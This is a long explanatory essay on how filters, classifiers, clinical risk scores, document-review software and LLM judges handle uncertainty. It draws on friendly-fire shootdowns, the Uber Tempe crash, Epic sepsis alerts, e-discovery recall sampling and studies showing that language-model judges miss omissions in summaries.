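An ordinary accuracy score, such as the average error, doesn't show whether a filter understates its uncertainty, because it ignores the variance the filter reported. The normalised estimation error squared, or NEES, is the squared difference between the estimate and the truth, divided by the stated variance and averaged over all cases. For a single quantity, it should be 1. Fusing the two radars as if they were independent gives 3.6 / 2 = 1.8, which shows overconfidence. Covariance intersection gives 3.6 / 4 = 0.9, or 0.5 if the radars really are independent.

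When a filter estimates several quantities together, the average should equal the number of quantities. *An EKF-SLAM algorithm with consistency properties* (2015), a paper on robots that map their surroundings, divides the average by that number so that the target is always 1.

The test needs enough cases. *A Normal Variance Mixture Model for Robust Kalman Filtering* (2025) describes the usual chi-square test of whether a departure from the target could be due to chance. With 100 independent cases of a single quantity, a sound filter's average falls between 0.74 and 1.30 in 95% of tests, so an average of 1.8 is a clear failure. With only 10 cases, the range widens to 0.32 to 2.05, and 1.8 would pass. Successive moments of one track don't count as independent cases, because an error at one moment tends to persist into the next. *Recursive Distributed Collaborative Aided Inertial Navigation*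 (2024) describes a single run as an inadequate check and averages over many simulated runs instead.

The larger difficulty is that NEES requires the true state. *Kalman Filter Auto-tuning through Enforcing Chi-Squared Normalized Error Distributions with Bayesian Optimization* (2023) points out that engineers have this only in simulation or when a separate, more accurate system is also measuring it. A second test compares each new measurement with the filter's prediction, so it works on live data.

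This live test can mislead badly when sources share an error. If one radar's estimate is used to predict the other's reading, independent errors should produce an average squared difference of 8. With a correlation of 0.8 between their errors, the average is only 1.6, because the two radars tend to be wrong together. The score is then 1.6 / 8 = 0.2, which makes the system look too cautious. An engineer who responded by lowering the stated variances would make an overconfident system worse. When sources agree more closely than independent errors would predict, they may share an error, so a buyer should ask for at least some tests against known positions.

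Neural networks now supply some of the variances that filters use. If a network understates its errors, the filter gives the network's readings too much weight. *CoCo-InEKF* (2026) tested a network that helps a robot estimate its own motion from the points where it touches its surroundings. The network produces a covariance for each point's velocity, whereas many such systems label each point as in contact or not. The filter can therefore give a slipping foot less weight than a firmly planted one.

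The test used 100 simulated dance motions and measured how often the NEES fell within its 95% range. The version with learned covariances matched or beat a filter given the true contact states, and versions with yes-or-no labels were less consistent overall. Nobody had trained the network to do well on this test, which makes the result more convincing. But the result comes from simulations of one kind of robot. A network that identifies vehicles in drone video may estimate its own errors much less reliably, especially in weather or terrain missing from its training data, and would need the same test on its own task.

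### Measurements assigned to the wrong object

Everything so far assumes that the readings come from the same object. Suppose a filter is tracking an aircraft at kilometre 0, with a variance of 4. It then receives a reading from a second aircraft at kilometre 6, also with a variance of 4. If the filter assigns that reading to the first aircraft, the fused position is kilometre 3 and the variance falls to 2. The 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 5.8, which contains neither aircraft.

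A tracker can avoid this by accounting for both possibilities. If the reading is equally likely to belong to either aircraft, the first aircraft's estimated position is either still 0, with a variance of 4, or 3, with a variance of 2. Averaging the two possibilities gives an estimate of 1.5 with a variance of 5.25. The doubt about which aircraft produced the reading makes the position less certain than before, as it should. Keeping the two possibilities separate preserves more information, which is useful because a later reading may rule one of them out.

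Matching tracks is harder when they come from different systems. The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, reviewed how the Patriot, an American air-defence missile system, performed in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The board found that the links and the ability that Patriot, radar aircraft and warships needed to routinely share and match their tracks were "simply not there", although people tended to assume that this was happening.

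### One label for a doubtful identity: the Patriot shootdowns

Tracking software also has to decide what an object is. A variance measures how far off a position may be, but it can't represent uncertainty about whether the object is a missile or a friendly jet. That requires a probability for each, but many systems show only a single label.

On 22 March 2003 a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning to base, killing both crew members. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the battery's screen showed a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, heading straight for the battery. The software had chosen this label partly from the jet's flight path as it began to descend. Its criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation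 missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. If they had waited, the software would probably have changed the label as the jet's path changed, but the symbol didn't show them how uncertain the classification was.

The other evidence was the lack of a reply to the radar's identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, a coded signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The inquiry concluded that the Tornado didn't answer because its IFF equipment had a fault unknown to the crew, most likely a power failure. The battery also lacked one set of codes, which every coalition aircraft used. So no reply could mean a missile, a friendly jet with broken IFF equipment, or a friendly jet answering in a code that the battery couldn't check.

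The lack of an IFF reply was also weaker evidence of an enemy missile than it seemed, because friendly aircraft far outnumbered enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board counted 41,000 coalition sorties and nine ballistic missile engagements. If IFF had failed on one sortie in 1,000, about 41 friendly flights would not have replied. The actual failure rate is not public, but the board said the encrypted mode performed "very poorly", as it had in many exercises.

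In April a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Washington Post, 2004) reports that operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile. Their three matching judgements would be only slightly stronger evidence than one if all three relied on the same tracks or the same classification rules.

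The designers had reason to doubt the labels. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), an Army Research Laboratory review, reports that a series of operational tests had shown that the software could misclassify targets. Upgrades did not fully fix the problem, and operators' training left out the warning and taught them to trust the system. Two of the 11 engagements by American Patriot units were of friendly aircraft. The error rate was another uncertainty that was not passed on from the people who tested the system to the people who used it.

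The board recommended giving operators more control. It also accepted that largely automatic operation would be necessary under heavy missile attack, and judged at least eight of the nine ballistic missile engagements successful. More control would help only if operators could see the evidence behind a label, because an operator who sees only "missile" has little basis for overruling it. A display could add "loose match, no IFF reply, one code set not loaded" in a single line.

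A similar failure occurred in December 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 that its crew had identified as a cruise missile. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes the Navy's investigation. The ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) system had several intermittent faults, including a failure to match replies to the tracks on its shared radar network. The sailors on watch did not know the system wasn't working, so they couldn't tell whether an aircraft had failed to send a friendly reply or the check itself had failed. The Navy still held the captain responsible, because the information available to the ship as a whole did not justify firing.

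Friendly fire has continued since. *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) reports that Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15Es in March 2026 and that an American aircraft brought down an F-16 in December. The F-16 investigation is still under way.

### A changed label that erased the past: Uber in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself at night in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the US, reconstructed what the software did. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), includes a timeline, shortened here.

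| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
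| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors detected the woman more than five seconds before the crash, and the car tracked her until impact. But whenever the software reclassified her, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It treated anything labelled "other" as standing still and generally expected a vehicle or bicycle to follow its lane, so none of these predictions had her walking across the road.

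Her earlier positions were evidence that she was moving, however the software labeled her, because two positions a second apart give a speed and direction for any object, even an unidentified one. A better design stores the motion separately from the label, so that doubt about one doesn't erase the other. Uber later changed its software to keep the history when a label changes. The constant switching between labels was also a sign that the software couldn't identify something near the car's path, which could have been a reason to slow down.

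A correct prediction would have left time to stop. The car was 74 metres (243 feet) from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the crash, and about 48 metres away at 2.6 seconds. At just under 45 miles an hour, it needed about 42 metres to stop when braking within the software's own limits, ignoring any delay. When the software detected the emergency, 1.2 seconds before the crash, the car could no longer stop in time. Uber had also programmed a one-second pause before emergency braking to avoid reacting to false alarms, and the software did not alert the operator when the pause began.

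The NTSB named the operator's inattention, rather than the software, as the probable cause, as she had been looking down towards her phone. It listed Uber's poor safety management as a contributing factor. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. But Uber was relying on her to catch the software's mistakes, and nothing showed her when the software was having trouble.

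Uber had also switched off the car's built-in emergency braking while its own system was driving, partly because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other. Volvo, the manufacturer, simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming perfect sensors, and its braking avoided a collision in 17. A second system with its own rules for detecting a hazard might have made up for the lost history.

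### Good data, wrong report: USS Vincennes

Better fusion software can't prevent every such accident. On 3 July 1988, while fighting Iranian gunboats, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The crew believed the airliner was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards them. The Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) compared their statements with the ship's recordings. The radar and its computers had worked well, showing the airliner climbing throughout and transmitting only a civilian IFF code.

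The F-14 label came from an IFF reply assigned to the wrong aircraft. An operator had selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. His IFF equipment did not follow the selected aircraft automatically, so it kept listening near the airport for almost 90 seconds. It probably picked up a reply from a military aircraft on the ground. The ship's main computer never attached the military code to the airliner, but the operator did and announced a possible F-14. Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* adds that a sailor checked the airline schedule and found no matching flight, partly because of the dim light, a change of time zone and the flight's late departure.

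The reports of a descent are harder to explain. When the ship fired, the airliner was at about 12,950 feet and climbing, yet several of the crew remembered altitudes near 7,800 feet. The investigators suggested that stress had led one man to fit what he saw to the attack he expected, and that he might have misread range as altitude. *The Vicennes incident*, a Naval Postgraduate School paper, explores whether the crew instead mixed up the track numbers of two aircraft. The official investigation ruled out the data link having given two aircraft the same number. But its timeline shows that the airliner's number had changed from 4474 to 4131, and that an operator who later selected 4474 got an aircraft 110 nautical miles away. Anyone still using the old number would have read the wrong altitude.

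Whatever the cause, the correct altitude was available on the individual consoles. The large screens in front of the captain could not show it, and he relied on spoken reports. His senior air-defence officer passed on the report of a descent without looking at his own console. The captain of USS Sides, a nearby frigate, noted an altitude of 11,000 feet and judged the aircraft no threat to his ship.

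Senior officers disagreed about how much the false report mattered. General George Crist, who led Central Command, thought it might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it probably was not decisive, because the aircraft was approaching from a military airfield and did not answer warnings. The investigation found that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's computer data. It recommended exploring ways to show altitude on the large screens and make the IFF equipment follow the selected aircraft.

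## Turning a clinical risk score into an alert

Hospital software also reduces uncertain evidence to a single label when it alerts staff only if a patient's predicted risk exceeds a fixed cut-off. With a cut-off of 20%, patients at 1% and 19% look the same, and so do patients at 21% and 95%. How much this matters depends on the risk at which staff ought to act.

### When to treat

Let p be the probability that a patient has a disease. Let B be the benefit of treating someone who needs it and H the harm of treating someone who doesn't, in the same units. Compared with doing nothing, treatment has an expected gain of pB − (1 − p)H, which is positive when

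p > H / (H + B)

Suppose two wards use the same drug for suspected infections. The first has frail patients, for whom an untreated infection is very dangerous, so B is nine times H and the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. In the second, B is three times H, so the threshold is 25%. The software's supplier has set the alert at 20% for everyone.

| | First ward | Second ward |
|---|---|---|
| Treat above | 10% | 25% |
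| Expected gain from treating at 15% risk | +0.5H | −0.4H |
| Alert at 15% risk | No | No |
| Expected gain from treating at 22% risk | +1.2H | −0.12H |
| Alert at 22% risk | Yes | Yes |

The first ward gets no alert for a patient at 15% whom it should treat, while the second gets an alert for a patient at 22% whom it should not treat. No single cut-off would prevent both errors.

The ratio of B to H is also the number of needless treatments worth accepting for each needed one at the threshold. That number is nine in the first ward and three in the second. Clinicians may find it easier to agree on than values for B and H.

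### How uncertain is the 15%?

The risk is an estimate. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025) explain in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* that a different sample of past patients would have produced a different model, and so a different risk for the same person. The predictions vary more when the sample is small, when the developers try many possible predictors, or when the predictors are only weakly related to the outcome. They are also less certain for patients with unusual combinations of characteristics.

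One way to measure this is bootstrapping. The developers draw a random sample from their original patients, allowing repeats, rebuild the model from scratch and record its prediction for the patient in question. They repeat this perhaps 1,000 times and take the middle 95% of the predictions as an interval. A Bayesian model produces a distribution of plausible risks directly. Riley and colleagues built one model of death after a heart attack from 40,830 patients and another from 500. The model built from 500 patients estimated one patient's risk at 24%, with an interval from about 8% to 58%.

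A hospital that buys a finished model usually can't repeat this, because most models return only a single number. It can still compare the model's predictions with outcomes among its own patients. In one such test of a breast cancer recurrence model, patients with a predicted risk of 20% had an actual risk that was probably between 25% and 45%. That range describes the whole group, so it's less specific to one patient than a bootstrap interval, but a bootstrap interval can't show that a hospital's patients differ from those in the original data.

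Whether the interval should change what a doctor does is less clear. The expected gain from treatment rises linearly with p, so a doctor who must decide immediately needs only the average of the plausible risks. Two patients whose plausible risks average 15% should therefore get the same treatment, even if one has an interval of 13% to 17% and the other has an interval of 3% to 40%. Some researchers add that a patient given a 30% risk already knows the outcome is uncertain, and that a range around it is a needless complication.

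Riley and colleagues reply that the risk shown on the screen often isn't the average. They describe a man who would choose a biopsy for prostate cancer if his risk were at least 5%. The model's equation gives 5.1%, but the average of his bootstrap distribution is 4.7%, which reverses the decision. They are right, but a reversal like this rarely matters, because the two choices are almost equally good when the average is so close to the threshold. A 5% threshold means that B is 19 times H, so a biopsy at 4.7% has an expected net harm of only 0.06H.

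Their other argument, that doctors can often find out more before deciding, is stronger. Suppose the 15% in the first ward is the average of two equally plausible risks, 5% and 25%. Treating the patient without finding out more gains 0.5H on average. A doctor who could learn which risk was right would treat only at 25%, for an average gain of 0.75H, so learning this is worth up to 0.25H. If the plausible risks were 13% and 17%, both would be above the ward's threshold, so the doctor would treat either way and gain nothing by learning which was right. An interval is therefore most useful when it crosses the threshold.

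Riley and colleagues want models to report this uncertainty, but they don't want doctors to recite it to every patient. The patient groups they consulted generally wanted to know about it, though one member accepted that some people would not.

### Sepsis alerts

Epic Systems, which supplies electronic patient records, released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. At the cut-off studied, the model generated alerts for 6,971 stays, only about 12% of which involved sepsis, and missed 1,709 sepsis cases. The absence of an alert was weak evidence against sepsis, which occurred in 5.4% of stays without an alert and 6.6% of all stays.

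The study also reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.63. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Epic had reported AUCs between 0.76 and 0.83. Part of the gap may come from how sepsis was defined. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes a researcher who objected that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes. But the 2026 paper *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies and found an AUC of 0.65. Epic told the journalist Vaidya in a statement that the review mostly covered its first-generation models.

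The second version of the sepsis model is clearly better than the first. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems. The new version had AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92 and outperformed the first at every site. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, although more than 100 healthcare organisations still had the original.

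The same score meant different things at different health systems, even though each had tuned the model to its own patients. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan needed a cut-off of 14 and Emory, in Atlanta, needed 37. A shared cut-off of 25 would have caught fewer than 60% at Michigan and more than 60% at the other three sites, where it would also have produced more false alerts. With separate cut-offs, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis.

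Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) report in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* that Epic suggests a threshold of 25 for a hospital's first evaluation. They also warn that the score, which runs from 0 to 100, is not a probability. A ward can't compare the score with H/(H + B) until someone has used local records to work out how often patients with each score develop sepsis.

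Tuttle and colleagues ran the untuned model silently in three hospitals around Boston and counted its errors in two ways. Counting each hospital stay once, they found six false alerts for every true one and an AUC of 0.86. When they instead checked every hour whether a high score was followed by sepsis within eight hours, they found 24 false alerts for every true one and an AUC of 0.62. The second count is closer to what a nurse needs to know when an alert appears, though a single patient whose score stays high for hours can add many false alerts to it.

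Under the treatment rule, acting on every alert is worthwhile if B is more than six times H on the first count, or more than 24 times H on the second. A quick bedside check might meet that condition because its H is small, while giving everyone antibiotics might not.

Hospitals often mute an alert for some hours after it first appears. Wong and colleagues found that an eight-hour mute greatly reduced the number of alerts, and they recommend the practice. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated the same mute, the AUC fell to 0.53, probably because an early false alert silenced a later true one. Their result comes from one hospital group and an untuned model, so it may not hold elsewhere, but it is still a good reason to test the muting rule together with the model. Neither study measured whether the alerts saved lives.

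The absence of an alert can also mean the model had too little data. The second version can't give a reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, and 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan were in that situation. The screen looks the same for these patients as for patients at low risk. Showing "Not yet scored, blood count outstanding" would distinguish the two groups.

### Probabilities and categories

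If the software shows a calibrated probability, each ward can apply its own treatment threshold. A ward with a threshold below 15% would treat a patient whose risk is 15%, while a ward with a higher threshold would not.

A few categories can work equally well if their boundaries match the thresholds in use. "Under 10%", "10% to 25%" and "over 25%" would lead both wards to the right decision for every patient. A third ward with a threshold of 15% would lose out, so the supplier needs to know who will read the categories. van Daalen, Sasidharan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Uncertainty Quantification for Oncology*, suggest traffic-light categories for how uncertain a prediction is, with limits that each clinic sets for itself. They fear that a single number would become a "magic cutoff", as happened with a fixed value that doctors use to separate benign from malignant growths on PET scans.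 (How well people read categories and probabilities is a separate question, which experiments on displays address.)

Categories can also mix up likelihood with analytic confidence. *Psychosis Prognosis Predictor* (van Opstal, Kia and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that predicts whether patients with a first episode of psychosis will recover from their symptoms. It sorts them into seven groups, from "definite no-remission" through "unsure" to "definite remission". To do this, it pulls the predicted probability towards the middle when the model is uncertain, so a prediction of 100% can become anything from 60% to 100%. A patient with a well-supported prediction of 60% and one with a very uncertain prediction of 100% could then end up in the same group. Their doctors might want to respond differently, and could do so if the software showed likelihood and analytic confidence separately.

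A doctor can set aside a prediction in the "unsure" groups, which is a form of deferral. The accuracy of the remaining predictions rose steeply as the researchers excluded more of the uncertain ones.

| Predictions used | Share of patients | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All, with a simple 50% cut-off | 100% | 61% |
| All except "unsure" | 90% | 67% |
| "Probable" and "definite" | 48% | 86% |
| "Definite" only | 16% | 95% |

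These figures are medians over six prediction tasks. Four of the tasks had only 72 patients each, so "definite" covered just 11 to 15 people per task, and nobody has tested the model on outside data. The 95% also doesn't apply to the other 84% of patients, who still need a decision and may well be the harder cases.

### Deferral rules

Deferral has its own thresholds. Suppose a test would settle whether the patient is infected, but would cause harm C through delay and discomfort. Without the test, the expected loss is pB if the doctor withholds treatment and (1 − p)H if the doctor gives it. The test is worthwhile when C is smaller than both, which means when p lies between C/B and 1 − C/H. If C is 0.6H, the first ward should test patients between about 7% and 40%, and the second those between 20% and 40%. A patient at 15% should be tested in the first ward but neither tested nor treated in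 the second. A supplier therefore needs to know the ward to choose the limits for deferral, just as it does to choose the cut-off for an alert.

A deferral system also needs a measure of uncertainty and a rule for using it. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (Maganti, 2026) tested the two separately on software that marks blood vessels in photographs of the retina. One measure came from running the model 30 times with random parts of the network switched off, and the other from rotating and flipping the image and checking whether the answer changed. Maganti combined each measure with three rules for choosing which pixels to pass to a person.

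| Measure of uncertainty | Rule for deferring | Pixels deferred | Fall in error rate among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random switching off | One cut-off for all images | 33% | 27% |
| Random switching off | Most uncertain quarter of each image | 25% | 42% |
| Random switching off | Uncertain and borderline pixels first | 11% | 49% |
| Rotating and flipping | One cut-off for all images | 13% | 55% |
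| Rotating and flipping | Most uncertain quarter of each image | 25% | 80% |
| Rotating and flipping | Uncertain and borderline pixels first | 12% | 55% |

The rows defer different numbers of pixels, so the 80% partly reflects a larger workload for the reviewer. It is fairer to compare them with deferral fixed at 10% of pixels. With random switching off, changing from one cut-off to the borderline rule improved the reduction in errors from 15% to 39%. Changing the measure as well improved it only to 43%. A buyer who asks how a product estimates uncertainty should also ask what it does with the estimate.

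Maganti found that a standard method of recalibrating the probabilities did not improve deferral. The method stretches or shrinks all the probabilities without changing their order, so the same pixels remain the most uncertain. Deferral depends on resolution, as the 1,000-case example suggests. Calibration does matter for the treatment threshold, because a ward that acts at a 10% risk needs that figure to be accurate.

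No rule of this kind can catch a confident error. If the model misses a thin vessel and labels it as background with high confidence, nobody reviews that pixel. The measures worked fairly well on photographs from two other collections, but in a separate test, mild noise and blur cut the benefit of deferral from 46% to 8%. The test set had only 20 images, and no clinicians took part, so the study can't show whether deferral would improve diagnosis.

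### The case for simple alerts

A probability in a patient's record is useful only if someone looks at it. The median patient in Wong and colleagues' Michigan data had 93 sepsis scores, too many for a nurse to read. Software therefore has to turn each score into a yes-or-no decision about whether to interrupt staff. If everyone who receives the alert faces the same decision with the same threshold, an alert set at that threshold loses no information they need for that decision. In an emergency, it also saves them the time it would take to work out what a number implies.

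When most alerts are false, staff start to ignore them, so each false alert makes them less likely to act on the next true one. H should include this effect, known as alert fatigue, which raises the threshold for interrupting. The alert could still read "Infection risk 15%, ward threshold 10%", so the doctor can see how close the case is to the threshold.

### What US rules expect clinicians to be able to review

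US law exempts some decision support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that the software be intended to let health professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on those recommendations. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives its current interpretation in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued in January. As Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains, the FDA regulates a product that fails the condition as a device, rather than banning it.

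According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling state the intended use, the patient population, the required inputs, and a plain-language account of how the developers built and validated the algorithm. These items describe the product in general, but Katten reports that the FDA also recommends that the software provide relevant patient-specific information and other "knowns and unknowns". A missing blood count would seem to be one of those unknowns.

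The FDA will also consider how urgent the decision is and how automated the software is, according to the National Law Review. This matters for sepsis, because a clinician with minutes to act may have no time to review anything. But the agency has relaxed its approach to software that gives a single clinically appropriate recommendation. Hooper Lundy reports that it won't enforce device requirements against such software, so a product doesn't always have to offer a list of options.

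The condition applies to recommendations that the software presents. When the first ward gets no alert for its patient at 15%, the doctor sees no recommendation and has nothing to review. A hospital can fix this by requiring every patient's record to show the score, its inputs and any missing data, whether or not there was an alert.

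## Checking what filters and summaries leave out

An omission is relevant evidence that a filter or summary leaves out. It gives the reader nothing to review, just as a clinician has nothing to review when no sepsis alert appears.

A reader can check a doubtful statement by looking for support in the source, but checking for omissions requires reading the whole source, deciding what matters and seeing whether the summary includes it. Lin, Welch and colleagues explain in *OmitEHR* (2026) that there is no fixed list of claims to verify when checking for omissions. They cite Kahl and colleagues, whose clinicians found 46 omissions but only 5 unsupported statements in 147 AI summaries of patient charts.

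A filter can also make evidence look more consistent than it is. Suppose 60 reports indicate that a factory makes weapons and 40 indicate that it doesn't. Software that selects reports resembling the analyst's question passes on half of the 60, because they mention weapons, but only a tenth of the 40, because most of them describe tractors. The analyst receives 30 of the first group and 4 of the second, so the share indicating weapons production rises from 60% to 88% without any new evidence. An analyst who knew the two pass rates could recover the original counts (30 / 0.5 = 60 and 4 / 0.1 = 40), but estimating those rates requires examining what the filter rejected.

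### Sampling the discarded documents

Lawyers have a well-developed way of checking what a filter leaves out. In American lawsuits, each side has to hand over the documents that meet the other side's requests, known as responsive documents. A large case can involve millions of pages, so software does much of the sorting. Grossman and Cormack call this technology-assisted review in their paper *Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery*. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, by Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, defines the two usual measures. Recall is the share of all responsive documents that the review finds, and precision is the share of the documents it picks that are responsive.

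Precision is easy to measure by reading a sample of the documents the software picked, but recall also depends on the ones it didn't pick. The elusion test therefore has a person read a random sample of the discarded documents. *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR*, published by ACEDS, an association of electronic-evidence specialists, explains why this test is replacing random samples of the whole collection. When responsive documents are rare, a sample of the whole collection must be very large to contain enough of them to measure recall.

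Suppose the software discards 100,000 documents, and a reviewer reads 300 of them at random and finds nothing relevant. If a share p of the discarded documents were relevant, the chance of drawing 300 irrelevant ones would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. The reviewer can therefore say with 95% confidence that no more than about 1% of the discarded documents are relevant, but that could still be about 1,000 documents. To lower that limit to 100, the reviewer would have to read about 3,000 documents at random and find nothing relevant.

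Whether missing 1,000 documents would be serious depends on how many relevant ones the software found. If it found 4,000, recall is at least 80%, but if it found 500, recall could be as low as 33%. When relevant documents are rare, even a useless filter can pass the test. If 0.5% of a collection is relevant and the software discards documents at random, a sample of 300 discards has a 22% chance of containing nothing relevant.

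ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that an elusion sample on its own can overestimate recall, and recommends also sampling the documents that reviewers accepted and rejected. *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (Gilbert, 2018), a US magistrate judge's order in a dispute over chicken prices, sets out how to do this. It calls for a sample of 500 accepted documents, 500 that a human reviewer rejected, and 2,000 that the software excluded before anyone read them. A lawyer who knows the case then judges all 3,000 without knowing which group each came from. Otherwise, the lawyer might expect the discarded documents to be irrelevant.

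Here is the calculation with invented numbers.

| Pile | Documents | Sampled | Relevant in sample | Estimated relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 10,000 | 500 | 450 | 9,000 |
| Rejected by a person | 20,000 | 500 | 10 | 400 |
| Excluded by software | 100,000 | 2,000 | 20 | 1,000 |

Estimated recall is 9,000 / (9,000 + 400 + 1,000), or 87%. Sampling only the last pile and trusting the reviewers about the rest would have given 10,000 / 11,000, or 91%.

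Under the order, a recall of 70% to 80% is consistent with an adequate review, but the parties must also consider whether the missed documents contain anything new and important or only repeat what the review had already found. This is sensible, because a missed duplicate would have added no information. Ahmadia and colleagues, three of whom work for a company that sells document-review software, write that federal courts have addressed adequate recall too rarely to give litigants a benchmark.

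Random sampling works well for estimating rates but is unlikely to find one crucial document. A sample of 300 documents from 100,000 has a 0.3% chance of including any particular report. A team facing a grave decision should therefore also search the discarded documents for evidence against its current view. It should exclude anything this search finds from the recall estimate, because those documents weren't drawn at random.

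The test also cannot find anything that never reached the collection under review. Gilbert's protocol assumes that earlier steps, such as keyword searches, left a complete enough collection. The Future Society and IEEE's *Model Protocol for Electronically Stored Information (ESI)* (2023) has a separate section on validating steps that exclude documents before the review. At Minab, the 2019 note reportedly never reached the target database, so sampling the rejected database records would not have found it.

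### What to report with the selected evidence

The decision maker needs a few lines on the search as well as the documents it found. For example:

> The software searched 104,000 messages and passed on 4,000, all relevant. An analyst read 300 of the other 100,000 and found nothing relevant, so up to about 1,000 relevant messages may remain unread. We could not open a further 2,300 encrypted files.

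The last sentence follows Gilbert's order, which requires each side to disclose files it could not process. The order also requires each side to hand over the responsive documents that the sample shows it missed, unless they are legally privileged. A decision maker should at least learn whether the missed documents support or contradict the selected ones. If most of them contradict the selected ones, as in the factory example, the filter produced some of the apparent agreement.

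### Asking a language model whether anything is missing

A summary leaves no separate set of discarded material to check, because one sentence can draw on several parts of a record and cover each only partly. A common check is to give the source and the summary to a second language model, called a judge, and ask it to find problems. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works on notes of medical consultations. The test used 500 pairs, each with a sound note and a copy containing one flaw. The flaw was a removed fact in 298 pairs and something added or altered in the other 202.

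Eight versions of the judge scored the notes against the transcripts. When the flawed copy contained an added or altered statement, they gave it the lower score in 79% to 94% of pairs, counting ties as half. When it lacked a fact, they gave it the lower score in only 50% to 63% of pairs, and guessing would give 50%. A yes-or-no judge flagged about 10% of the incomplete notes. After it was told to look for missing information as well, it flagged about 40% of them, but it also flagged 32% of the sound notes.

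Fox and colleagues suggest that omissions are harder for a judge to catch than false statements because they leave no text to find and quote. They replace the open question with many closed ones. The software first lists the facts in the transcript, without seeing the note, and then checks whether the note contains each one. This caught 25% of the incomplete notes and flagged 3% of sound ones. A single long prompt that told the model to follow the same procedure, with more room to reason, caught 37% of the incomplete notes and flagged 6% of sound ones. Both methods do far better than the open question but still miss most omissions.

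How the software combines the answers also matters. In a smaller test set, sound notes contained an average of 95.3% of the listed facts and incomplete notes 92.9%, so the average barely separates them. With both methods set to a 2% false-alarm rate, a cut-off on the average caught 8% of incomplete notes, while flagging any note that lacked a critical fact caught 21%. Averaging lost resolution here, as it did when 90% and 60% became 75%.

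The study comes from researchers at an AI evaluation company, who removed the facts artificially. The eight judges also had no allowance for extended reasoning. When a simple judge was given one, it improved from 57% to 67% on omissions, compared with 79% for fact-by-fact checking on the same pairs. So the weakness depends partly on settings, but more reasoning alone didn't remove it. Doctors may not share this weakness. In a study of AI-drafted patient messages by Biro and colleagues, cited by Fox and colleagues, physicians caught omissions about as often as errors, but only a quarter to a third of each.

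A good score from a language-model judge is therefore weak evidence that a summary is complete. A buyer should ask how often the judge detects omissions and how often it wrongly flags a complete summary as incomplete.

### How CARE sets its thresholds

*CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) also checks the source piece by piece, and adds a statistical limit on how much the check misses. It takes medical summaries written by another model and marks summary sentences that the source may not support, as well as source sentences that look important but may be missing from the summary.

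CARE first needs examples with known answers, so GPT-5 labels every sentence in a set of source documents. The labels record whether the sentence is important enough to belong in a good summary, using a human-written summary as a guide, and whether the AI summary covers it, even in paraphrase. An important sentence that the AI summary doesn't cover counts as a true omission.

Next, a cheaper model, GPT-5-mini, scores the same sentences without access to the human summary. It rates each sentence's importance and coverage five times on a three-level scale (1, 0.5 or 0), and CARE averages the ratings. A sentence rated "essential" (1) four times and "relevant" (0.5) once gets an importance score of 0.9. The non-coverage score is one minus the coverage score. After calibration, only this cheaper model has to run on new documents.

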